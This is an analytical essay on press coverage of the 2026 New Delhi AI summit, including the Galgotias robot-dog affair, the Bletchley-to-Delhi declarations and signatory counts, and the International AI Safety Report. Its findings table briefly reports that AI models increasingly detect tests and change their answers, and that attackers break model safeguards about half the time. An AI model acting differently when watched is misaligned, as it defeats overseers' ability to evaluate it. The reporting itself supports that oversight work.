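India planned the summit to show that it could build AI for its own people and for other developing countries. In the first four days, reporters also covered locked gates, a Chinese robot that a university said it had developed, a missing keynote speaker and two executives who would not hold hands. Anyone could understand these stories at a glance, while most of the official results were voluntary and took several paragraphs to explain. Some of these stories mattered more than others, and the robot was a reasonable test of the hosts' claim that India could build AI.

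### The first day

More than 70,000 people came on the opening day, Monday 16 February 2026, according to *Vaishnaw apologises for chaos at opening day of AI summit* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency. Around noon, security staff cleared the main hall for a visit by Narendra Modi, and the gates stayed shut until about six. The Wire, an independent Indian news site, quoted the co-founder of a voice-AI company who could not get back to the company's stand. Without Wi-Fi, visitors couldn't pay by phone, and those who had no cash went without food and water. Dhananjay Yadav, whose start-up makes wearable AI devices, said thieves took the devices after security staff told him to leave. Delhi police later recovered them.

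The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, apologised on Tuesday. PTI quotes him as saying, "If anybody has faced any problems yesterday, my apologies for that", and that a "war room" was dealing with complaints. He also called the turnout "phenomenal". *Chaos, overcrowding, theft plague India's much-hyped AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, reported that he had been "forced to publicly apologise for the complete organisational collapse". The queues were real, and APP took its facts from the Indian press, but Vaishnaw had not admitted to an organisational collapse.

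Journalists had trouble getting in themselves, which gave them reason to write about the queues. The Wire cited a Reuters report that many of them spent much of Monday trying to find out how to enter. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026), a round-up for Fortune, reports that some later had to argue with guards to bring in laptops, which the venue had banned. The article opens with Yoshua Bengio stuck in traffic on his way to discuss the International AI Safety Report, which he ended up doing over a blurry video link. Police had closed roads for visiting leaders, making it harder for everyone else to reach the summit.

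### How a Chinese robot became Indian

The robot story began when Neha Singh, who teaches communications at Galgotias University, a private institution near Delhi, introduced a robotic dog called Orion to the state television channel DD News. "This has been developed by the Centre of Excellence at Galgotias University", she said. Orion was a Unitree Go2, a Chinese product that anyone can buy online. News agencies gave prices ranging from $1,600 to $2,800.

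The government then helped spread the story. The IT ministry posted part of the DD News report, and Vaishnaw shared pictures of the robot in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is Hindi for India). Both later deleted their posts.

*From Orion to TJ* (2026), by the Indian media-criticism site Newslaundry, traced which outlets had promoted the robot. The DD News reporter had called it "quite naughty" and never checked whether it was for sale. University staff also told PTI that they had developed it. Another Go2 appeared under the name TJ at the stand of Wipro, an Indian technology company. A PTI caption called it Wipro's "dog robot", and the television channels News18 India and NDTV ran admiring reports without explaining where it came from.

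Newslaundry acknowledges that Wipro's representative did not claim the company had built TJ, so the coverage of TJ was careless, while the claim about Orion was false. In both cases, reporters treated a machine on a company's stand as that company's invention.

A paid press release gave Orion more publicity. NewsVoir's *Galgotias University Pavilion Emerges as a Key Attraction at AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls the robot "a major crowd puller" that demonstrated "intelligent systems integration". It never states that the university built the robot, so it was harder to disprove than Singh's remark. Newslaundry reported that PTI ran the release, but the copies on the news sites ThePrint and The Tribune came through another agency, ANI. An earlier Newslaundry investigation, *How 'press releases' published by ANI make their way to news portals* (2021), reported that NewsVoir is a public relations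 firm that pays ANI to carry its releases.

ANI labelled the Galgotias release an advertorial and disclaimed responsibility for its content. ThePrint added that its copy was "auto-generated from a syndicated feed", and The Tribune's copy of the NewsVoir text has a similar note about accuracy. All three publishers declined to vouch for what they ran, but a reader who missed the small print would have taken it for a news story on a newspaper's website.

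Galgotias also had business ties with several news companies. In *The making of Galgotias*, a Newslaundry investigation, Goyal (2026) reported that the university ran a media degree with the India Today Group and had hosted a youth summit for the Republic network. On 19 February, at the height of the scandal, the Economic Times printed the university's half-page advertisement about its investment in AI. These deals gave some outlets a reason to cover Galgotias favourably, but Goyal did not show that money bought any coverage of the robot. A simpler explanation for the DD News interview is that a reporter from the state channel, at the government's showcase, liked the robot and believed what they were told about it.

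### From correction to world headlines

Social media users identified the robot within hours of the clip spreading on 17 February. The university made things worse by denying that it had ever claimed to have built the dog and calling the criticism a "propaganda campaign". Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, called the denial "a plain falsehood", because Singh's words were on video. The next afternoon the university apologised and blamed Singh, who it said was "ill-informed" and had no permission to speak to the press.

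By then officials had told Galgotias to leave. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, would not discuss who was right and said, "we just don't want the controversy". According to PTI's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo*, the government told Parliament in March that the university had made a "misleading statement".

Alt News judged, without counting stories, that by Wednesday afternoon the affair had overshadowed everything else at the summit, including Modi and the visiting leaders. It listed Reuters, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and the BBC among the outlets covering the affair. Modi's speech the next day still got its own reports from the Associated Press and DW. Alt News also looked into a "drone soccer arena" on the same stand, which Singh had described as the university's own engineering. A reverse image search, which DD News could also have done, led to a very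 similar drone kit from a South Korean company.

Indian television had praised the robots but quickly began criticising the university. NDTV, which had reported that TJ was a hit, ran *'These Robot Dogs Are Chinese, Not Indian'*, with "Thrown Out" in the headline. Newslaundry's *TV Newsance 333* (2026), an episode of its programme about television news, described glowing coverage followed by confusion, outrage and finally "prime-time takedowns". Some of the criticism was also false. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that government fact-checkers had denied that Vaishnaw made a remark about the robot that a social media account attributed to him.

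The opposition Congress party kept the story going by accusing Modi's government of making India "a laughing stock" and asking whether the event was an AI summit or a "Modi PR show". Outlets with no interest in robots could then report the affair as national politics.

### One bad exhibit?

The state broadcaster defended the summit the same day. IANS's *Galgotias robot incident an isolated one, India at forefront of AI revolution* relayed a report by a correspondent for DD India, the state's international channel, that one disputed exhibit did not define the summit. The DD News interviewer, Tapas Bhattachary, similarly said he would not give up on India's young innovators just because one exhibitor among hundreds had not been "upfront".

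They had a point about numbers, since more than 900 organisations exhibited. But the IANS report never mentions that a sister channel had broadcast the false claim. It also repeats the original mistake by passing on exhibitors' boasts, such as a drone company's claim of 3.6 million autonomous deliveries, with no sign that anyone had checked them. Some or all of them may be true, but after Orion readers had good reason to want evidence.

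Foreign news outlets linked the robot to India's wider AI ambitions. *Indian university leaves AI summit after presenting Chinese robot as its own*, a Reuters-based report in Pakistan's Express Tribune, said it had cast "an uncomfortable spotlight" on those ambitions. Roy's Associated Press report, *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (2026), described the "high stakes" for a country trying to attract billions of dollars and prove it could innovate. DW (2026) enjoyed the irony of an Indian university appearing to appropriate Chinese intellectual property.

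However, some of the harshest criticism came from India. The Tribune's *Robot dog debacle raises tough questions* called the summit a mirror of "everything that is wrong" with Indian research and innovation, although the newspaper's website had carried the university's press release. People's Democracy (2026), the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), called Galgotias "an almost perfect symbol" of a national strategy with plenty of publicity and little technical substance. In the trade press, Srivastava's *Beyond Galgotias* blamed incentives that reward institutions for appearing on the right stage.

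Srivastava's version is the easiest to defend. A purchased robot is weak evidence of whether Indian engineers can build AI, and several of them had brought working models to the same halls. *Scaling the summit* (2026), a retrospective in Shaastra, a magazine from the technology institute IIT Madras, lists language models from the start-up Sarvam AI and one from IIT Bombay that works in 22 Indian languages. But the affair showed that a false claim could pass through a university, the state broadcaster and a minister's social media account before anyone stopped it.

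### The missing speaker and the raised fists

Two more stories broke on Thursday 19 February. In the morning, Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote address, while the press was examining his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His foundation, which had confirmed days earlier that he would speak, said the decision was meant "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities". It would not tell Reuters whether Epstein was the reason.

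Reuters' *Bill Gates pulls out of India AI summit amid Epstein scrutiny* called the withdrawal a "fresh blow" to an event "already marred by organizational lapses, a robot row and complaints of traffic chaos". Reuters used almost the same words in its report on the photograph that day. This wording joined unrelated events into a single story of failure, in which any new mishap became further evidence. The organisers were responsible for the queues and for what they let people exhibit, but they could hardly have prevented a scandal about Gates's past.

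The photograph was taken on the main stage, where Modi joined hands with the executives beside him and prompted all 13 to raise their arms in a chain. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were standing next to each other, raised separate fists instead. Deccan Herald's *'Awkward': Sam Altman refuses to hold Anthropic CEO's hand* mentioned the previous day's viral "global embarrassment" before describing the rivalry. Bloomberg's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) began, "Once a rival, always a rival."

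Altman said he had been confused about what to do. *Modi's AI unity pose turns awkward for Altman and Amodei* (Vengattil, 2026) reports that many social media users saw an "AI cold war" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The rivalry was real, but there was much better evidence of it than a few awkward seconds on a stage, since Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and the companies had just quarrelled over Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements.

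Modi had meant the pose to publicise a policy. O'Brien (2026), in *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired*, reported for the Associated Press that Modi called the executives up as part of a commitment to "inclusive and multilingual" AI. The same day, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the companies' promises on usage data and language testing. The picture spread worldwide, but O'Brien gave Modi's commitment one clause before turning to the two companies' history, and Vengattil left it out.

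### What happened to the policy news

News about money was overshadowed least. Both Reuters stories mention the investment pledges, the largest of which, from Reliance, came on the day of the photograph. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) led with the American companies' business and treated the raised fists as one "viral moment" further down. India's decision on Friday to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, was less prominent. Jett and Perlo's NBC report covered it after Gates, the photograph and the robot, and left the companies' two promises until nearly the end.

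Some outlets ran articles devoted to policy. On 23 February, the day Nolan's round-up of the chaos appeared, Fortune (2026) published a separate article on the declaration, the alliance and the promises. A reading list for The Ken's Indian business podcast *A tale of two AI summits* (2026) includes a New York Times article about India seeking a path between the United States and China. Policy coverage was available, but readers were more likely to come across the robot dog story first.

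The mishaps were probably not the main reason the companies' promises got so little coverage. The companies' more demanding promises in Seoul also got little separate attention, even though there was no robot dog to report on there. Alexandra Reeves Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, told Axios that she had seen a "dwindling focus on concrete deliverables" from summit to summit. Without the robot dog and the photograph, editors would probably have used the space for investment deals or Modi's diplomacy.

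### Trivia or a fair test?

Krishnan argued that the robot row threatened to "overshadow the good work other exhibitors are doing" (Khaleej Times, *Chinese-made robodog sparks furor at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Newslaundry, a critic of the government, partly agreed. Its reporters visited the exhibition and found Indian teams, absent from the viral clips, building practical tools for hospitals, farmers and speakers of Indian languages.

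The complaint is most justified for the photograph, which, like Rishi Sunak's interview with Elon Musk in 2023, let reporters write about personalities at a meeting about policy. Readers learned almost nothing from it about the summit or its host. The queues deserved coverage because officials had presented public access as a way to democratise AI, then shut the public out for half a day so that the prime minister could visit. But a whole week of coverage was too much, since Shaastra found "some semblance of order" by the second day.

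The robot was the fairest test, because India had invited the world to see what it could build and a minister had held up this machine as an example. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2026), an Indian group critical of the summit, ranked the robot as more serious than the handholding. The affair also led to useful reporting. The Tribune's *Bigger than IITs', Galgotias' stall raises eyebrows days after exit* (2026) found that organisers had given Galgotias University 155 square metres, while five leading public institutions shared 130. Goyal found that Galgotias claimed to have filed 2,430 patents between 2017 and 2024, nearly as many as the far more distinguished IIT Madras had filed since 1975. Why anyone accepted the university's claims without checking them matters more than where it bought the robot, and both reports raised that question.

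The affair also caused trouble for honest exhibitors. Shaastra reported that a start-up from Patna, which was showing a humanoid robot, had to keep assuring visitors that it was "not pulling a Galgotias". The empty Galgotias stand, according to the same report, remained popular with visitors for the rest of the summit.

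## How did the press report the declarations and the countries that refused to sign?

Reporters usually summarised a summit's declaration by naming the powerful countries that had or hadn't signed it. They emphasised that China had signed at Bletchley Park, that the United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, and that all three had agreed in New Delhi. Over the same period, the declarations came to include less about severe risks, but this change made few headlines.

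The Seoul summit produced two main texts, one from leaders and one from ministers, so the table has five rows. The numbers come from published government lists, except those for New Delhi, which come from India's IT minister and later news reports.

| Text | Endorsed by | On severe risk | Angle in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible from the most capable models | China and the West agree on AI's dangers |
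| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Developers of frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" | Sometimes confused with the ministers' statement |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Governments will identify thresholds for severe risk | Countries will set "red lines" |
| Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing specific; praise for earlier summits' work on safety | The United States and Britain refuse to sign |
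| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations; three more countries within days | The word "safety" does not appear | The United States, China and Britain all sign |

### China signs at Bletchley but not in Seoul

The British government presented China's agreement as an achievement from the start. It announced a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations "including the United States and China" in the first sentence of its press release of 1 November (UK government, 2023). *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, a Reuters report by James and Suleiman (2023), also named the two countries in its first sentence. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, headlines "largely focused on the remarkable feat" of getting China, the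 EU and the United States to sign together.

Some reports also made the text sound more alarming than it was. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) had "Declaration Of AI's Danger" in its headline and reported that the countries had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". In the version of the declaration on the UK government's website, the governments wrote only that the most significant capabilities of the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. They began with AI's "enormous global opportunities".

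China's part in the summit was smaller than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2023) reported that Britain wanted China "in the room, but at arm's length", and quoted the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as saying that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. A Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended closed government meetings on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement on testing new models that came out of that day's talks, names ten countries and the EU but not China.

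The same ten countries and the EU appear in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China had never belonged to the leaders' group, so it did not drop out between the two summits. The hosts did invite China to the ministers' day in Seoul, but it is not among the 27 countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which were also on the Bletchley list, are missing too, but Mexico and New Zealand were added, so the total fell by only one.

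China's signature, the main news from Bletchley, was absent from the Seoul statement six months later. A reporter who looked only at the total number of signatories would have missed the change. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had the 27 nations and their "red lines" in its headline. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) repeated the hosts' themes. In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* led with low-power computer chips and counted the EU as a 28th country. None of these headlines mentioned China, though reporters should at least have asked Beijing about its absence.

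### The refusal in Paris

China signed the Paris declaration, but Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States did not. Hallam's (2025) report for DW, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, opened by noting that France and India had secured Beijing's signature "but not London or Washington's". Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report, described a "setback" to President Macron's attempt to build a consensus. Worldcrunch, which publishes international journalism in English, paid little attention to AI in its analysis of the refusal. It noted that the declaration was the first international document drafted since Donald Trump's return to office, and concluded that the United States was "going its own way".

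The refusals dominated the news, as CSIS observed, but some outlets led with the countries that had signed. China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, left the refusals out of the headline. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had agreed on "open, ethical AI". Its headline listed the United States as the only exception, and the first sentence added Britain.

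Outlets also disagreed about how many had signed. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 names: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The BBC reported 60 countries and Computer Weekly reported 61, while *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, in the personnel management magazine HRD, reported 64 signatories. Some outlets evidently counted the two organisations as countries. Others may have had a later list, since the French presidency had said that more governments could still sign.

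People from more than 100 countries took part in the summit, and many of those countries besides the United States and Britain did not sign. Writing for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are on the Bletchley list of signatories but not on this summit's list. They may not all have refused, because a government could have stayed away or still been waiting for approval at home. Almost none of the headlines about the two countries refusing gave readers a reason to ask about the others.

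Editors had good reason to concentrate on those two countries because, as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted, they host most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Monaco and the Vatican signed, but their signatures have little effect on how anyone builds frontier AI.

### How an "inclusive and sustainable" text became a "safety" declaration

Some news outlets presented the Paris statement as being about AI safety, although its title does not refer to safety. Semafor ran the headline *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), but the article's opening sentence correctly described the text as a call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Tech.co's headline was *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. BGR, an American technology site, reported that the two countries had declined to sign "an international statement on safe AI development".

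Other outlets avoided the mistake. The BBC's headline, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, was neutral, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* called the text an "inclusive AI statement" in its headline. The official title was also easy to find. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), an early report in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, gave it in the first sentence.

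The label probably came from one phrase in the declaration, whose signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In its opening sentence, the Financial Times reported that the two countries had refused to sign a declaration to ensure that AI was "safe, secure and trustworthy", which is only the end of that list. It quoted the whole list further down, but anyone who read only the opening would have taken the document for a safety agreement. There is no proof that other outlets copied the Financial Times, and they could have shortened the list the same way themselves.

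The mistake was easier to make because the first summit was called the AI Safety Summit and both countries had signed the earlier declarations. A refusal to sign a "safety declaration" was also consistent with JD Vance's remark about AI safety that day, and "safety declaration" fits into a headline much more easily than the official title.

The Paris text contains "safe" or "safety" six times, including twice in lists of adjectives and once in the name of the Bletchley summit. Only one short paragraph is about safety. In it, the signatories praise the work at Bletchley and Seoul, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They mention neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that "you had to squint to find anything safety related" in the statement's 799 words.

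Journalists could have known this before the summit, because Transformer's *Leaked* had printed the draft, dated 30 January. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, found "effectively nothing except for platitudes". But Nick Moës of The Future Society, a research group, welcomed its plan to monitor AI's energy use as an "important step forward". A week later, Transformer reported that the final text was identical. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained on the summit's first day that the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

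Some people who worried about catastrophic risk thought governments should refuse to sign. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it considered the statement extremely vague and unambitious. Zvi Mowshowitz called the text "actively worse than nothing". He quoted the commentator Daniel Eth, who wrote that the United States should refuse to sign if the text did omit loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

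The word "safety" in the headlines therefore reversed this part of the story. A government that refused to sign out of concern for safety, as the Future of Life Institute advised, would have appeared in Semafor's headline as an opponent of an "AI safety declaration". The label suited the American attitude but poorly described the document and Britain's stated reasons for not signing it.

### Why did Britain refuse?

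The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Officials told the BBC that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. They also denied that the government was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

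Few people found the government's explanation satisfying. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it was unclear. That objection is also odd because the text was not binding.

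Commentators offered their own explanations for Britain's refusal. *AI summit in Paris*, from the German technology publisher heise online, cited reports that London did not want to oppose the US, the leading AI nation, and saw little point in a declaration without it. A commentary in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the refusal to a "strategic alignment with the US" and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, writing for RUSI, had instead suggested that Britain might be defending what it began at Bletchley.

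Britain's refusal to sign revealed little by itself, as the opposing British reactions reported by the BBC show. Neither was based on the government's stated reason. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact thought the refusal endangered Britain's reputation for "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed it because members wanted to keep working closely with American partners and worried that environmental promises would conflict with the industry's need for energy.

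That reason fits the text. The statement contains nothing about threats to national security, and its passage on governance mostly refers to work elsewhere. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a set of voluntary principles that does not include the word "safety" and does not seem to answer the "harder questions" any better. One obvious difference was that the United States also signed. This doesn't prove that Britain was following Washington in 2025, and the government may have changed its mind about the value of joining in. It does make the official explanation look incomplete, though reporters in Paris could not have known that.

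Bradley had predicted the outcome better than most. When Transformer published the draft, he said that signing would not be in the new American administration's interest and that, if it declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

### What did the Americans object to?

The public heard the American government's reasons mainly from Vance's speech and unnamed officials. Hallam asked in a subheading why the United States had declined to sign, and answered with the speech. The speech was good evidence of the administration's attitude to regulation, but not of what it disliked in the statement, which does not mention the European laws that Vance attacked.

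Politico, cited by heise online, reported that the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" were the obstacle to signing. An official from a country that signed told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. One of the statement's six priorities was to strengthen international cooperation and coordinate governance. Transformer had expected trouble over the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" as soon as it saw the draft.

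According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had set three conditions: no mention of existential risk, of AI's environmental impact or of the United Nations. The published statement met only the first. It does not mention existential risk, but it covers AI's energy use and refers to several UN agreements.

The evidence that Washington had existential risk removed from the text is weak. The subject was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and the wording did not change afterwards. The French organisers, whose chief had dismissed such dangers as science fiction, seem to have needed little persuading to leave the subject out.

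The United States and the Future of Life Institute both opposed signing, but for nearly opposite reasons. The institute wanted stronger commitments on the dangers of advanced AI. The US administration reportedly wanted the declaration to leave out the gravest of those dangers and say less about the environment and international institutions.

### Nearly everyone signs in New Delhi

A year later, the reports from India emphasised agreement. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India, named the United States, Britain and China in its headline. Bhavsar (2026) named the same three and the EU at the top of *AI Impact Summit 2026*, an article for the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. These were fair choices, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris.

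Several reports repeated the government's description of the declaration almost unedited. An official release called it a "significant milestone in global cooperation", and the phrase appears in ThePrint, in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) and in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The News On AIR report, from the state broadcaster, does not indicate that the phrase came from a release.

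The number of signatories caused even more confusion than in Paris. The release gave the total as 88 "countries and international organisations", but Bhavsar's headline gave it as 88 countries. The Pioneer had 81 nations in its headline and the official 88 in the article. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the correct breakdown of 86 countries and two organisations in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

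Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, making 89 countries and two organisations. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted all 91 as nations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU, leaving out the other organisation. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India gave a total of 92 countries, which probably includes another late endorsement and may also count the organisations as countries.

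These mistakes hardly matter, but they show where reporters' attention went. The contents of the declaration were much less exciting. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) described the principles as voluntary. Millennium Post's *AI for All* reported that the signatories promised to build a "shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". Their seven subjects included the "trustworthiness" and "energy efficiency" of AI systems. The American administration, which disliked multilateral governance, could accept this more easily than the Paris text, although its officials may also have signed as a courtesy to India, which joined their supply-chain alliance that week.

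### What does a signature count measure?

A signature count is convenient for reporters on deadline because the host supplies the number, readers understand it immediately, and a superpower's refusal to sign adds conflict to the story. It takes longer to explain what the signatories promised, especially when the declaration commits them to very little.

A declaration can also attract more signatories because its text is weak. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text, settling on what they all accept "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". She added that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories share an understanding of them. Governments can likewise support "trustworthy AI" whether they want firm rules or none.

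The four summits seem to fit this pattern, since Bletchley's declaration had the most direct language about catastrophe and the fewest countries of the three full-sized summits. But the guest lists also grew. All 28 countries at Bletchley agreed to the text, a higher rate than in Paris, where the language was weaker and the host had invited far more governments. Comparisons between summits also depend on which document is counted. CSIS gave 29 signatories for Bletchley, 11 for Seoul and 61 for Paris, which looks like a collapse followed by a recovery. The Seoul figure is for the leaders' declaration, and counting the ministers' statement instead raises it to 28, close to Bletchley's total.

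The signatures were also not all separate judgments of the text. The EU and its 27 members provided 28 of the 60 signatures in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so events at the summit did not affect their decision.

Most reports on the day of the Paris summit were about the two governments that refused to sign its statement. Comparing the statement with earlier summit texts would have produced a better story. In Seoul, 27 governments and the EU promised to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The Seoul leaders' declaration also supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The Paris statement contains no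 thresholds and no plan to develop them, an omission Transformer pointed out before the summit. Of the 27 governments, 21 signed it, though officials may have continued work on thresholds elsewhere.

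## How was the International AI Safety Report covered?

Journalists covered both full editions of the International AI Safety Report when they came out, but mostly mentioned the report as background once the summits began. In early 2025, several articles led with the most frightening dangers it described or with the opinions of its chair, Yoshua Bengio. In 2026, some led with deepfakes and AI companions, and others with the absence of the United States from the countries backing the report.

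The British government announced the report at Bletchley Park and asked Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts review published research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of tasks). They describe what it can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage those risks, but make no policy recommendations. The AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that don't work, but if it waits for proof, the harm may happen before it acts. Much of the report is therefore about how sure anyone can be of each risk, which is hard to convey in a headline.

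### A climate panel for AI?

The comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, came from the organisers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's research institute in Montreal, called the report "inspired by" the IPCC's work. Bengio made a similar comparison in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. Both the IPCC and the AI report summarise existing research for governments and leave policy decisions to them. The AI report's writers must also explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about its procedures.

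The main difference is who approves the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. For the AI report, each government nominates an expert to an advisory panel that gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to include. This lets them publish every year and prevents governments from weakening the text. But a government doesn't endorse the findings by nominating an expert. Readers who know how the IPCC works could easily take "backed by 30 countries" to mean that those governments approved the findings.

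### What each edition found

| Edition | Date | Some main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve; all technical methods for reducing the risks had limitations |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | The effect on jobs was likely to be "profound"; new models could produce step-by-step guides to making pathogens and toxins; opinion on loss of control varied greatly |
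| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Leading systems could complete over 60 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from about 40 per cent in January; models increasingly noticed when they were being tested |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Skilled attackers could break a model's safeguards about half the time with ten attempts; the number of companies with risk frameworks had more than doubled |
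| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Reliable testing before release had become harder; AI systems could not yet escape human control; several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices make biological weapons |

The message of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was hard to turn into news. A British foreword praised the report for showing "the significant gaps in our current knowledge". The report also came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, which itself got little coverage.

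News outlets emphasized different parts of the 298-page first full edition. The Associated Press story, which the Virginia television station WSLS published as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025), began with the danger of AI "fueling widespread job losses, enabling terrorism or running amok". In the Guardian, Milmo's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (2025) put jobs first and the environment second. Lowey's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025) focused on the growing ability of AI to pursue a goal with little human help. Global Relay's news service for compliance staff ran the calmest headline, *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

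All four articles had a basis in the report, but the Associated Press listed together three dangers with very different amounts of evidence behind them. Economists already had data on which jobs AI might affect, while experts disagreed about whether AI "running amok" was plausible.

The organisers added the shorter Key Updates because AI was changing too fast for one report a year, but even these dated quickly. According to the October press release (International AI Safety Report, 2025), the best score on the software problems had risen from over 60 to over 70 per cent since the writers finished the text. The release's heading, "First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released", mentioned none of the findings. The most striking one, that models change their answers when they detect a test, came last of three. The November release for the second update, *International AI Safety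 Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), had the same kind of heading (International AI Safety Report, 2025), although the ease of breaking safeguards would have made a good headline.

The Guardian again published a list of key points for the second full report, *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Deepfakes moved from last of six subjects in the 2025 list to second of seven, while jobs fell from first to last. The Guardian had built its Bletchley feature around the fear of extinction, but it now promoted the report with harms that people already knew from daily life.

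The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as subjects. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) still listed the environment among the threats the report covered.

The Guardian's choice to feature deepfakes reflected the report's publicity as well as a newspaper's taste for familiar topics. The International AI Safety Report (2026) made deepfakes one of six highlights in its press release, though they are missing from the report's list of key developments.

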